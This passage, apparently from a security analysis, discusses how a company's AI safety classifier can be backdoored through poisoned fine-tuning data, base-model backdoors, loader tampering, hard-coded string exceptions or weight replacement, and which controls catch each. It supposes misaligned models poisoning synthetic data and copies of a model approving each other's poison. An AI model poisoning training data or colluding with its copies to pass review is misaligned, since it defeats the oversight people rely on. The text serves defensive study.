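Bowers and colleagues' only recommendation to AI companies is to restrict access to the classifier's fine-tuning dataset. Banerjee and Aarne also want more than one person to approve every change. They suspect that companies vet fine-tuning data less strictly than pretraining data because companies expect attackers to poison the public internet and think less about the threat from their own staff. They offer no evidence from inside any company for this.

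Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures slow people down, and that dividing knowledge of the filters among separate teams concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. Restricting access also leaves fewer people who might happen to notice a strange example. A company can reduce this last problem by letting many people read the data but only a few change it. Senior staff need particular attention because they can often override security controls and have a plausible reason for unusual access.

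AI systems now need watching as well as people. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Language models also write the classifier's training examples. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned models among the likely attackers and recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example. It would also make sense to give each AI agent its own signing key, so that its changes don't appear under the name of the employee who started it.

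Requiring two approvals gives little protection if both come from copies of the same model. If a misaligned model prepared the data, another copy might have the same misalignment and approve the poisoned data. The second reviewer should be a person or an unrelated model. A person should also be able to see what the first model changed without relying on its summary.

Outsiders may also be able to reach the training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that people outside a company can poison a classifier that the company retrains on attacks seen in use. Limiting employees' access doesn't prevent this, so a company that retrains this way has to check data from its users as strictly as data its staff add.

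### What data checks miss

Some poisoned data looks ordinary even to a reader who knows what to look for. Draganov and colleagues created training examples that made models favour a chosen person, country or religion without openly mentioning it. The two filters that had caught every example with the made-up trigger word caught less than 6% of this poison. A version of the language-model filter that was given a full description of the attack did hardly better. The bias also survived in most cases when another model rewrote every answer. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly concludes that most defences applied during training largely fail when poisoned examples look statistically normal.

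It is unclear how far this threatens a safety classifier. Draganov and colleagues planted an attitude, which can be spread across thousands of innocent sentences, while the backdoor in the classifier study depended on plainly wrong labels. The Draganov attack also depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and the version with a trigger used data that was half poisoned. An insider who can add only a few dozen examples could not copy that, but one who controls the model that generates all the synthetic data might, and reading the data, even all of it, would then not be a safe defence.

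Data checks also cover only one of the places where someone can interfere with a classifier. The base model may already contain a backdoor that would leave no trace in the fine-tuning data. NSA and its partners advise asking a base model's supplier to certify that the model's training data contained nothing *known* to be compromised, which is a weak assurance against poison that nobody has found. The code around the classifier may contain an exception for a fixed string. The training program might also add poisoned examples as it loads the data, leaving the stored files clean, so reviewers should check the examples that the program passes to the model.

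Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks made at different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. Even a perfect check of the data cannot detect that someone has replaced the finished classifier. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing the weights after training and regularly comparing the classifier in use with the signed version, which would catch a replacement but not a backdoor that was already in the weights when the company signed them.
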